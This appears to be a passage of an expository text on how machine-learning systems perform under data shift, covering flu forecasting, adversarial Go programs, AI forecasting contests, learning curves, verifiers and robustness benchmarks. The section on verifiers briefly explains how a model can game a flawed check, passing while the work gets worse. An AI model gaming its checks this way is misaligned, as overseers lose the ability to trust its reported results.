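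### Google Flu Trends and the Fragile Families Challenge

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of American doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. Google's engineers analysed 50 million queries and selected 45 variables. According to Gigerenzer, the system had learned that flu comes in winter, so when swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, its estimates were too low for months. The engineers raised the number of variables to about 160, and the new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. Google shut the system down in 2015 after two more updates.

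*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that uses only the most recent week's share of visits and predicts that this week's will be the same. From March 2007 to August 2015, the rule was wrong by 9% on average and Google Flu Trends by 20%. The rule also did better in every year.

The two methods did not have the same information. The rule used official figures from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), while Google's engineers had chosen to leave past CDC reports out of their model. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014), in *The Parable of Google Flu*, found that combining the search data with delayed CDC figures, and recalibrating the model over time, gave substantially better estimates than either source alone, so the searches did contain useful information. A follow-up, *Google Flu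 Trends Still Appears Sick*, gives another likely cause of the model's errors: Google kept changing its search algorithm, which altered the data the model relied on.

Castle's reply to Katsikopoulos and colleagues, *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, objects that they confuse simplicity with adaptability. The one-number rule is both simple and adaptable, so we can't tell from its success which property mattered. Gigerenzer himself cites a later comparison in which no model beat the rule for forecasts one or two weeks ahead, but a neural network predicted best at three to four weeks. Castle seems to be right. The biggest problem with Google Flu Trends was probably that nothing adjusted its estimates towards the latest official figures, and engineers can correct that without making the model simpler.

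The other well-known case is *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020), in which 160 teams received data on 4,242 American families. The data included 12,942 variables, collected from the child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They received the outcomes for half the families, and the organisers scored their predictions on other families. The score was R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average of the training data. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and only about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression with four variables chosen by an expert did almost as well.

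Gigerenzer cites this challenge in support of the stable-world principle, but it did not test prediction in a changing world. The scored families were a random part of the same group, interviewed in the same years, so the world did not change between training and test. Gigerenzer himself distinguishes predicting within a population from predicting beyond it. The low scores must have come from chance, unrecorded causes, or too few families. Later work suggests that larger sets of records help with some outcomes. Savcisens and colleagues (2023), in *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, trained a transformer on registers covering millions of Danes and predicted early deaths better than the other methods they tried. But they predicted death rather than eviction, and the comparison doesn't show how much the American scores would have risen with more data.

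Stability and predictability are therefore separate requirements. A fair roulette wheel is perfectly stable, and no amount of data will help anyone predict it.

### Drift, reactions and opponents

Some domains drift, meaning that they change for reasons unrelated to the system. A new strain of flu appears, a laboratory replaces its scanners, or a profession causes concept shift by revising its conventions. Drift is the easiest kind of instability to study because its past speed can be measured from old records, though they can't be used to predict when the next change will come.

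In other domains, people change their behaviour because of the prediction. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Performative Prediction*. They write D(θ) for the distribution of cases that results when an organisation uses a model with parameters θ. If the organisation then retrains on those cases, the next parameters are

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,[\ell(z;\theta)]$$

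which means the parameters with the lowest loss on the data that the previous model helped to create. Perdomo and colleagues proved that for well-behaved losses this process settles down if the distribution responds weakly enough to changes in the model.

For example, suppose an app predicts how many people will visit a beach, and some of them stay at home when it predicts a crowd, so attendance is 1,000 minus half the prediction. A prediction of 1,000 brings 500 people. If the app is retrained each time to predict the latest attendance, it next predicts 500, which brings 750 people, and then 750, which brings 625. The predictions approach about 667, where prediction and attendance match. Now suppose people react more strongly, and each predicted visitor keeps 1.2 people away. A prediction of 1,000 leaves the beach empty, a prediction of zero brings 1,000 people, and retraining on the latest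 attendance repeats this cycle indefinitely.

Reaching a stable point is not always good, because it means only that the model is the best fit to the data it produces. The typhoid doctor had reached one, and the same can happen when police patrol the streets where a program predicts crime and then record more crime there. Even when predictions in such a domain are accurate, an engineer still has to ask what would have happened without them.

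Opponents are people who gain when the system makes a mistake, such as fraudsters, spammers and the other player in a game. They search for the inputs it handles worst and then produce more of them, so its average accuracy on past cases poorly predicts how it will perform against opponents.

Opponents can do this even where the rules never change, as in Go. KataGo is a Go program that learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program to beat it, which won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The second program won by a trick, without playing Go well in the ordinary sense. It let KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of its own, then surrounded the ring, which KataGo failed to defend until it was too late. The trick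 also worked on other strong programs, and a human expert learned to use it without a computer's help.

A follow-up, *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), tested three defences, including further training against such attacks. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with variants of the same trick.

By Gigerenzer's criteria, Go is about as favourable as a domain can be, because it is well defined and stable, and the supply of data is limited only by computing time. Stability guarantees that the right answer to a given position won't change, but not that the training games covered the positions an opponent can steer towards. Self-play had evidently produced too few large rings of stones in danger of capture.

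### Forecasting programs that use current information

The strongest evidence against the stable-world principle comes from contests in forecasting world events. Elections, wars and company decisions plainly belong to a large world, yet complex programs have recently become competitive with good human forecasters at predicting them.

These programs use large language models whose parameters may be months old, but they work with current information. Cassi AI's system, for example, breaks a question into smaller ones, runs searches, and filters the results for relevance and recency. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews the reasoning and produces the final probability.

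Metaculus, a forecasting platform, compares teams of bots with teams of professional forecasters on questions whose answers nobody yet knows. These contests are better evidence than tests on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* warns that in such tests, information about the outcome often leaks into the research. In the second quarter of 2025, the bot team scored −20.03 against the professionals, where zero means equal performance. In the spring of 2026, it scored −1.25 on 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, and nine of the ten outscored every individual bot, but the difference between the teams was no longer statistically significant.

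On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours on it and a couple of thousand dollars on computing and data. The article adds that the human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that the cup's forecasts extend only four months ahead.

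Whether AI has caught up with the best human forecasters is less certain. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. The human forecasts dated from 2024, so the institute had to extrapolate. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and updated their forecasts little, unlike in their normal work. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute itself acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time and plans a new round of human forecasts.

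Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy market prices. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters receive the current price from a prediction platform, and the forecasts of GPT-4.5, an older model, had a correlation of 0.994 with that price. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had beaten it after a correction for the number of tests. This weakens the claim that the AI systems have independent insight into events. It also weakens the same claim about the superforecasters, whose median forecast came close to beating the price but did not.

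Even after these discounts, the contests refute a strong version of the stable-world principle, in which complex algorithms must do badly wherever unexpected things happen. They fit well with a weaker version, in which events may change unexpectedly as long as evidence relates to outcomes in much the same way from the latest news until the date in question. A forecasting program that searches the news before it answers has recent evidence, as the one-number flu rule does, so this condition is usually easy to meet for a question about the next four months.

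Forecasting is harder when the usual rates are changing. Good forecasters typically start from how often similar things have happened and adjust a little. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, this method has repeatedly led the best human and AI forecasters to underestimate progress in AI. Some experts regard these misses as one correlated error and expect them to even out. The essay also says researchers have yet to establish that AI systems can forecast many years ahead or predict what a policy would cause.

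A program that predicts the future as accurately as people do may still not be accurate enough to act alone, because both may predict it poorly.

### Questions to ask of a domain

An engineer can answer most of these from existing records and a few conversations with the people who do the work.

1. Would the same case have had the same correct answer five years ago? Experts can re-judge a sample of old cases without seeing the recorded answers. Disagreement may mean that standards have moved, or that experts never agreed in the first place, so two of them should judge each case.
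2. How long does it take to learn the correct answer, and how much does the domain change in that time? If loans take five years to resolve and the bank's customers change every two, the newest usable labels are already out of date.
3. Do the records show what would have happened otherwise? A bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.
4. Does a model trained on earlier years beat a rule that repeats the latest value when both predict later years? If it doesn't, the extra history may be doing harm.
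5. How much of the outcome can anyone predict, even when nothing changes? A regression with a handful of variables gives a first idea, as it did for the Fragile Families data.
6. Who controls the inputs? A supplier that updates a sensor, a form or a search engine can break the system without knowing that it exists.
7. Who will see the predictions, and what might they do differently? If reactions are likely, a limited trial with a comparison group will reveal more than past records can.
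8. Does anybody profit from the system's mistakes? If so, the engineer should pay people to attack it before it goes into use, and should not take fixed rules or a high average score as protection.
9. Can the system obtain current information for each case, and how quickly can engineers retrain it? A fast-changing domain may still be suitable if fresh data arrive faster than the domain changes.

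## Estimating how much relevant data is enough

Gigerenzer's stable-world principle requires large amounts of data as well as stability. Only relevant data count towards that amount, meaning examples or checked attempts that cover the cases the system will handle in use. A bank with ten million loan records has almost no relevant data on a kind of loan it began to offer last month.

### Learning curves

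An engineer can estimate what more data would be worth by training the same kind of network on larger and larger samples and measuring the error on held-out cases each time. The results usually lie close to the curve

$$\text{error}(N) = aN^{-b} + c$$

where N is the number of training examples and a sets the scale. The floor, c, is the error that remains however many examples the engineer adds, for instance because the inputs lack some of the necessary information. The exponent b determines how quickly the rest of the error shrinks. Halving it takes $2^{1/b}$ times as much data, which is about 7 times at b = 0.35 and about 1,000 times at b = 0.1.

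*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness et al., 2017) found power-law curves in every domain it tested. The exponents differed between applications, and the paper concluded that engineers have to measure them. It also found that networks trained on very little data do little better than guessing, so a pilot study that is too small may show no improvement. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (Rosenfeld, 2021) modelled the error as a joint function of data and network size. A curve can therefore flatten because the network is too small, even though more data would help a larger one.

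Suppose a pilot gives errors of 25%, 21% and 17.8% with 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 examples. The second doubling reduced the error by 80% as much as the first. If that ratio holds for further doublings, b is 0.32, the floor is 5%, and reaching an error of 10% would take about 74,000 examples. But if the third measurement had been 18.0%, the same calculation would give a floor of 9%, and reaching 10% would take about 800,000 examples. A test set of 10,000 cases is too small to distinguish 17.8% from 18.0% reliably, since the standard error at that level is almost 0.4 percentage points. An engineer needs more doublings and a larger test set before basing a budget on such a curve. Even a well-measured curve applies only to data from the same distribution as the pilot data.

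### Cases that never appeared in the records

Suppose a company has logged 1,000,000 customer requests and sorted them into kinds, and 20,000 of those kinds occur exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, gives the chance that the next request is of a kind the company has never seen:

$$\frac{n_1}{N} = \frac{20{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 2\%$$

Here N is the number of logged requests and n₁ is the number of kinds that occur once. The estimate works because a request taken at random from the log is much like a new one. Exactly 20,000 of the million logged requests have no other of their kind in the log, so about 2% of new requests should also have no precedent. At 5,000 requests a day, that is about 100 a day.

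The estimate assumes independent draws from an unchanging distribution, so it will be too low if customers start asking for new things. It also depends on what the company counts as a kind. Nearly every request is new if the company sorts them by exact wording, but none is if it uses ten broad headings. It can sensibly group cases that need the same handling. The 2% is not an error rate, because a network may generalise correctly to a kind of case it hasn't seen. But the company has no past examples of these cases to test it on, and a similar lack of examples is partly why it is hard to decide how many test miles a driverless car needs.

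Rare cases help explain why exponents differ so much. Imagine a program that memorises the right answer for each kind of case it meets and fails on all other kinds. Its expected error after N cases is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^N$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of kind i. If the probability of the i-th most common kind is proportional to $i^{-s}$, this error falls roughly as $N^{-(1-1/s)}$. The exponent is 0.5 when s is 2. When s is 1.1, rare kinds make up much more of the total and the exponent is about 0.09, so halving the error takes some 2,000 times as many cases. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, built a toy model that can produce a power law with any positive exponent. In simpler models with a fixed number of dimensions, the error typically falls as $N^{-1/2}$ or $N^{-1}$.

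### How often a fact or concept occurs in training

Language models also do worse on rare material. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal and colleagues (2022) used software to count the pretraining documents that mentioned both the people, places or things in a factual question and those in its answer. The models they studied, which had up to 176 billion parameters, answered more accurately when there were more such documents. They also report evidence that the relationship is causal. They estimate that the models of the time would have had to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with little support in the data.

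Models have improved greatly on average since then, but *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), describes persistent failures on rare, specialist, cultural and time-dependent knowledge. Kandpal and colleagues found that letting a model look up relevant documents before it answers is a cheaper remedy than making it larger. This works when somebody has written down the missing fact, but it helps less with a skill that nobody has described.

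Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found a similar pattern in models that link images to text. They compared how often each concept occurred in the pretraining data with how accurately the models recognised it without further training. Each tenfold increase in frequency added about the same amount of accuracy. For example, if going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of a bird species adds five percentage points, the next five points take another 9,000 pictures and the five after that take 90,000. Accuracy was significantly lower for concepts that never occurred in the data. The trend can't continue forever, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, and part of it may exist because some common concepts are easier to recognise.

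### Variety of tasks

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós and colleagues (2023) varied the number of training tasks while keeping the amount of data fixed. They trained transformers on 128 million sequences of numerical examples. Each sequence came from one regression task, which the network had to infer from the examples in the prompt. With up to about 64 tasks, the network saw two million or more sequences per task and behaved as if every new problem must be one of those tasks. It was therefore close to optimal on the training tasks but unable to solve new ones.

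When the same number of training sequences was spread over many more tasks, the networks could solve new ones. In experiments with small transformers, this change happened at about 2,900 tasks. Beyond that, the networks learned much as they would have with an unlimited supply of different tasks. The number is specific to this artificial problem and doesn't carry over to office work, but the result agrees with Li and Webb's finding that a larger vocabulary made small networks learn a rule instead of a shortcut. An engineer who already has many records from one customer will probably gain more from records of new customers than from more records of the same one.

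### Making data where no record exists

Many workplaces keep the finished document but no record of the steps that led to it. One remedy is to record experts with software as they demonstrate the task. Demonstrations are expensive, but they may be the only way to get started. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied an eight-billion-parameter language model that almost never completed tasks in a simulated science laboratory, even after long training by trial and error. After fine-tuning on a mixture that included expert demonstrations, it succeeded 18% of the time, and further trial and error added another 20 percentage points. David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, accept in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation can produce competence, but think it unlikely to take a system beyond human ability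 on many important tasks.

Simulation replaces recorded data with computing power. *Computational Power and the Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Hwang, 2018) gives the example of a robot arm that can make far more attempts by practising on virtual objects than on a warehouse of real ones. In contests, a program can generate its own data by playing against itself. AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, reached champion level at Go, chess and shogi this way, without any human games. But self-play needs rules that determine who won, and two copies of a program negotiating with each other can't find out what customers want.

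A language model can also write training examples itself. This synthetic data is easy to produce, but it contains the model's own mistakes unless it is checked independently. Silver and Sutton add that a continually improving learner will soon have little left to learn from any fixed method of generating examples.

A reinforcement-learning environment supplies an independent check. It consists of a starting state, the actions available to the model, and a verifier, which is a procedure that checks whether an attempt succeeded. *UI-Mate* (2026), which describes a system that operates computer programs through their screens, automates the construction of such tasks because writing them by hand is expensive. Every verifier R has to satisfy

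$$R(\mathcal{E}_0) = 0, \qquad R(\mathcal{E}^*) = 1$$

where $\mathcal{E}_0$ is the starting state of the computer and $\mathcal{E}^*$ is a correctly finished one. A verifier can pass this test and still be wrong. If the instruction is to move a file and the verifier looks only in the new folder, a model that copies the file and leaves the original behind will pass. The developers therefore added a second stage that tests the verifiers against the instructions and repairs them.

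### How a verifier turns computing power into training data

A verifier labels a program's attempts automatically, so more computing time produces more labelled data. Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a program that writes mathematical proofs in a formal language. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more using software that checks each step.

In a common form of this training, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and each attempt i receives a weight

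$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

where $R_i$ is its score. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, with a score of 1 against 0 for the rest, its weight is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4. If all eight fail, none of them differs from the average, so the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has a 57% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, but at 1% the chance is only 8%. This is why the model in the science laboratory needed demonstrations first.

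In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei argues that how easily people can train AI to do a task is proportional to how easily they can check the result. He lists five favourable conditions: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the check measures quality accurately, and it can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them. A sudoku meets most of these conditions, but a new diet doesn't, because testing it takes years, even though anyone can propose one in a sentence. Preparation, such as writing an answer key or software tests, can make checking easier.

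Wei predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. His evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to verify. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because, as Wei himself says, benchmarks without easy checks struggle to become popular, which leaves few hard-to-check tasks for comparison. The prediction is also hard to disprove, since anyone can say that an unsolved task wasn't solvable. The narrower claim, that training is much easier when checks are accurate and take little effort, follows from how the training works and doesn't depend on the benchmarks.

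Wei's other example, Google's AlphaEvolve, shows that a verifier can sometimes remove the need to generalise. The system proposes and checks many solutions to a single problem, such as fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest larger hexagon. Its method doesn't have to work on other problems, because the verifier confirms the answer to this one.

In *Verifiability*, Andrej Karpathy (2025) argues that in the 1980s, the best sign that a computer could take over a task was that somebody could specify the steps. He thinks the best sign now is that a system can practise the task, which requires an environment that can be reset, allows many attempts and scores them automatically. For other tasks, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that skills generalise from tasks that can be scored automatically. He expects creative and strategic work to lag for this reason.

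Silver and Sutton are more optimistic about such work. They point out that many results in the world are measurable, such as exam marks, sales, energy use and heart rates, and they propose combining these into rewards that users can adjust. They also acknowledge that earlier programs mastered simulated problems with precise rewards but did not progress to open-ended ones. Their proposal would let systems practise a wider range of tasks. A later section discusses whether it could ever cover all office work.

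### Slow checks, gamed checks and incomplete simulators

Real measurements are often slow. A teaching program may not get an exam result for months, and the result also depends on the pupil's school, family and health. Human checking is slow too. A person who spent one minute on each of AlphaProof's 100 million proofs would have needed more than 800 working years.

Even a small error rate in the verifier can spoil the data, for the same reason that the medical test gave mostly false alarms when the illness was rare. If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts and the verifier wrongly passes 1% of the failures, about half of the attempts that training reinforces are wrong. Training can also make a trick that always passes the check more common, because the trick gets a higher average score than honest attempts. The score then rises while the work gets worse, and only a separate check, such as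 an expert reading a sample, will reveal the problem.

Simulators cause problems when they leave out something that matters in use. Hwang expected simulation to work better for robots handling objects than for ecosystems or group behaviour, whose underlying forces people don't understand well enough to program. A simulator can also provide help that won't be available elsewhere. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained a language model in a grid world that listed the valid actions at every step. After this training, the model's score in a simulated online shop fell from 28.6 to 10.3. They concluded that the model had come to depend on the list, making it a shortcut in the sense used earlier.

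### Transfer from practised tasks to others

Xi and colleagues trained models with three and seven billion parameters in one of five environments at a time. The models' scores rose by 15 to 79 points in the environment they were trained in, but by an average of only about 3.4 points in the others. Transfer within an environment was much better, with the larger model gaining 60 points on hard shopping tasks after training only on easy ones. Training in several environments, mixed together or one after another, gave good results across all of them.

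Liu and colleagues found that training a model in one environment can lower its success in another. After training on simulated household tasks, their model's success rate in an online shop fell from 34.4% to 15.2%. The model had learned to shop in a short training run just before, so that skill may have been fragile. But training in the shop also lowered its success on household tasks, from 25.8% to 10.8%, although it had received no special training on those. Realism did not reliably predict which environments did least harm. Training on an abstract puzzle about pushing boxes preserved other abilities better than training on household tasks did. Adding irrelevant details to the household descriptions, such as the colour of a wall, reduced the loss, and the shopping success rate fell to 23.8% rather than 15.2%. Liu and colleagues studied only four environments, so they describe their account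 of what makes a good one as indicative.

All these environments have a verifier, so they don't test Karpathy's harder case. Attempts to extend verifiers beyond mathematics and code have often stayed close to those domains. According to *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), several used reference answers of only about ten words. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) had earlier reported some broader transfer. Models trained on mathematics by reinforcement learning also did well in other domains, while models fine-tuned on mathematics did not.

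In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested transfer to open-ended conversation directly. They trained a four-billion-parameter model on 5,000 mathematics problems using a verifier. Its accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 71.6% to 79.8%, and its score on a programming test rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the problems contained almost no programming. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers to open-ended requests, its score rose from 4.3% to 29.9%. A similar model trained with a verifier on 46 times as many questions, from many subjects, reached only 30.3%.

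Yin and colleagues trained the same starting model on 5,000 conversational requests and scored its answers with a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people prefer. The trained model reached 61.2% on AlpacaEval and did almost as well in mathematics as the model trained with the verifier. The AlpacaEval judge was another language model, which may favour the same kinds of answers as the reward model, but the advantage remained on a second test that discounted length and formatting.

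These models were small, and larger ones may transfer more. But the experiment suggests that practice on checkable problems improves performance on other tasks only up to a point, even with far more problems. The reward model did better, but it had been trained on a large collection of human preferences. An engineer whose task has no verifier should therefore expect to pay for human judgements of that task.

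## Measuring how performance changes when the data shift

A random held-out test set comes from the same sources as the training data. To estimate how a network will perform on data from other sources, an engineer has to keep whole hospitals, cameras or years out of training and test on those.

### Holding out whole sites

Suppose a company has tissue slides from ten hospitals. It might use six hospitals for training, two for choosing among versions of the network, and two for the final test. The two used for choosing are kept out of training because the version that does best on slides from familiar hospitals may not do best elsewhere. Researchers disagree about how much this helps. On the DomainBed benchmark, choosing by held-out cases from the training sites had worked better, but Koh and colleagues found that using unfamiliar sites worked as well or better on the ten datasets of WILDS.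 One possible reason is that WILDS has many more sites and they are more alike.

Data that change over time are split by date. In the satellite task in WILDS, networks train on images from before 2013, engineers choose among them using images from 2013 to 2015, and the final test uses images from 2016 onwards. The table gives results on six of the datasets for networks that were standard in 2020.

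| Task | What the shifted test measures | Ordinary score | Score under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue | A new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Naming animals in photographs | New cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Detecting heads of wheat | New countries | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Completing computer code | New software projects | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| Flagging toxic comments | The worst-served group | 92.2 | 56.0 |
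| Predicting stars from reviews | The customer at the 10th percentile | 71.9 | 53.8 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the animal task, where the score gives rare species as much weight as common ones. The comments task shows why an engineer should report the score for the worst group as well as the average. Each group consists of comments that mention a particular identity, such as a religion or a race. One network was right 92.2% of the time overall but only 56.0% of the time in its worst group.

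Koh and colleagues picked these datasets because the drops were large, so the table doesn't show how often shifts do harm. They also tested shifts that had very little effect. For example, networks that listed the kinds of object in a driving scene performed nearly as well in new places, weather and times of day, and several shifts in Amazon and Yelp reviews lowered performance by only a few points.

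### Separating the shift from the difficulty of the cases

A lower score at a new site doesn't prove that the shift caused the drop, because the cases there may be harder. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and crowded heads are harder for any network to detect. Koh and colleagues therefore trained a second network on a mixture that included some images from the test countries, and tested it on other images from those countries. It scored 63.3%, against 49.6% for the network trained without images from those countries. Since both scores come from the same countries, denser wheat can't explain the difference.

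The same check can also show that the shift is not the cause of poor performance. Koh and colleagues used records of New York police stops to predict whether a person stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Performance differed greatly by race and location, but networks trained specifically on the groups with the worst results did no better on those groups. The researchers suspect that the records for those groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. If so, collecting more of the same records would not help.

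Shifts can also make each other worse. In the satellite task, accuracy differed between regions only when the test images also came from later years. Separate tests on new regions and new years would not have revealed this, so the test should combine the changes that will occur together in use.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test

For most of the 2010s, researchers compared image classifiers on the same ImageNet test photographs, and many suspected that years of tuning had fitted the networks to those pictures. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building a new test set from photographs uploaded to Flickr, the original source, in about the same period. They gave paid online workers instructions modelled on the original ones. Every network they tested did worse on the 10,000 new photographs, typically by 11 to 14 percentage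 points. The best network's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

With S for the old test set, S′ for the new one, and P and Q for the distributions they came from, the change in a network's error splits into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_P) + (L_P - L_Q) + (L_Q - L_{S'})$$

Tuning on the old test, the shift in the data and chance can each contribute to the drop in accuracy on the new test. With 10,000 photographs, chance accounts for about one percentage point at most. Each percentage point that networks gained on the old test came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one. If tuning were the main cause, the newest networks should have gained less on the new test than on the old one, because they had the most tuning behind them. Recht and colleagues therefore blame the shift, although they can't exclude a kind of tuning that contributed equally to every network's drop.

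They also found that a small shift could do this. For each photograph, they recorded the share of workers who had picked it as an example of its class, and they assembled three correctly labelled test sets from the same pool. When the average share was 73%, accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. At 85% it was 3.2 points lower, and at 93% it was 2.1 points higher. The difference of about 14 points between the first and third sets was roughly the range between the best and worst convolutional networks in the study, excluding AlexNet (2012) and a few networks designed to match it.

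### Corrupted images and ObjectNet

An engineer can also create a shift by altering existing test images. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs to which software has added noise, blur, imitation weather and other damage. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counts 75 such corruptions. Accuracy on unaltered images improved greatly between AlexNet and the later ResNet networks, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no change in relative robustness, a measure based on the extra errors that corruption causes.

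Tests that artificially alter existing photographs, for example by blurring them, need no new labels, and the engineer knows exactly what has changed. But they are a poor substitute for testing on photographs from a new source. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions and found that robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. A blur test is still worth running if the cameras in use will produce blurred pictures.

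ObjectNet (2019) consists of new photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), it has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet, and the best networks of the time did about 40–45% worse on it than on ImageNet. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Borji objects that part of the drop reflects a harder task, because networks designed to recognise single objects were given whole cluttered scenes. Taori and colleagues point out that he still found a substantial drop after allowing for doubtful labels. ObjectNet's licence forbids tuning models on it, which gives some protection against the overfitting to test sets that Recht and colleagues were looking for.

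### Accuracy on the line

Recht and colleagues noticed that if they plotted each network's accuracy on the new ImageNet test against its accuracy on the old one, the points fell close to a straight line:

$$\text{new accuracy} \approx 1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2$$

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, looked for such lines elsewhere, using more than 3,000 trained models. The lines are straighter on a probit scale, which replaces each accuracy a with Φ⁻¹(a), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This stretches out the differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, a line accounted for 99.7% of the variation for one rebuilt version of CIFAR-10 and 98.4% for the satellite images. Changing a network's size, the length of its training or the number of its training examples moved it along the line but not off it. Even old methods other than neural networks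 fell on the same line.

Recht and colleagues suggest a simple way in which this could happen. Suppose each image has a difficulty, normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and a network of skill s classifies an image of difficulty t correctly with probability Φ(s − t). Its accuracy on the whole test is then

$$a = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

so Φ⁻¹(a) is a linear function of s. This is true of both tests, so the two transformed accuracies are also linear functions of each other. For example, if a shift lowers every transformed accuracy by 0.4, a network that scored 90% falls to about 81%, and one that scored 70% falls to about 55%. The better network loses less without having any special resistance to the shift. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't claim that it is the true explanation.

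The pattern fails in some cases. On the tumour slides from WILDS, Miller and colleagues found that networks with 95% accuracy at the hospitals they were trained on scored between about 50%, no better than guessing, and 95% at the new one. Averaging ten training runs of each network did not remove the scatter. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images also weakened the linear relationship, which then accounted for only 44% of the variation. The figure rose to 93% when the noise had the same covariance as the images, meaning that its pixels varied together in the same way.

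No one can yet predict which shifts will produce a straight line when networks' accuracy on the new data is plotted against their ordinary accuracy. An engineer can find out by testing several networks of differing ordinary accuracy on labelled cases from the new site. If the points fall on a line, improving ordinary accuracy should also improve accuracy at the new site. If they scatter, as they did for the tumour slides, ordinary accuracy is nearly useless for choosing between networks.

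### Effective robustness

Because better networks usually do better under shift as well, a high score on a shifted test may reflect nothing more than good ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues separate the two by comparing a network with the line. They define its effective robustness as

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_Q(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_P(f))$$

where acc_P and acc_Q are its ordinary and shifted accuracies, and β gives the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. They fitted β to 78 networks trained on ImageNet in standard ways, after transforming the accuracies with the logit, log(a/(1 − a)), which has much the same effect as the probit.

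Suppose a network scores 72.3% on the original ImageNet test. The formula from Recht and colleagues predicts a score of about 60% on the rebuilt test. If the network scores 65%, its effective robustness is about 5 percentage points.

This network may still be less accurate under shift than the one it was made from. Suppose the engineer made it by modifying an ordinary network that scored 80% on the old test and 68.6% on the new one, exactly on the line. The change has raised effective robustness from zero to 5 points but lowered accuracy under shift by 3.6 points. Taori and colleagues call the change in accuracy under shift relative robustness, and want an improvement to be positive on both measures. On video frames, some networks trained to resist adversarial images have positive effective robustness but lower accuracy than they would without that training.

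Few of the 204 networks did well on both measures. The main exceptions were trained on much more data than ImageNet contains, but they gained only about one or two points, and one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

### CLIP and the dispute over its training data

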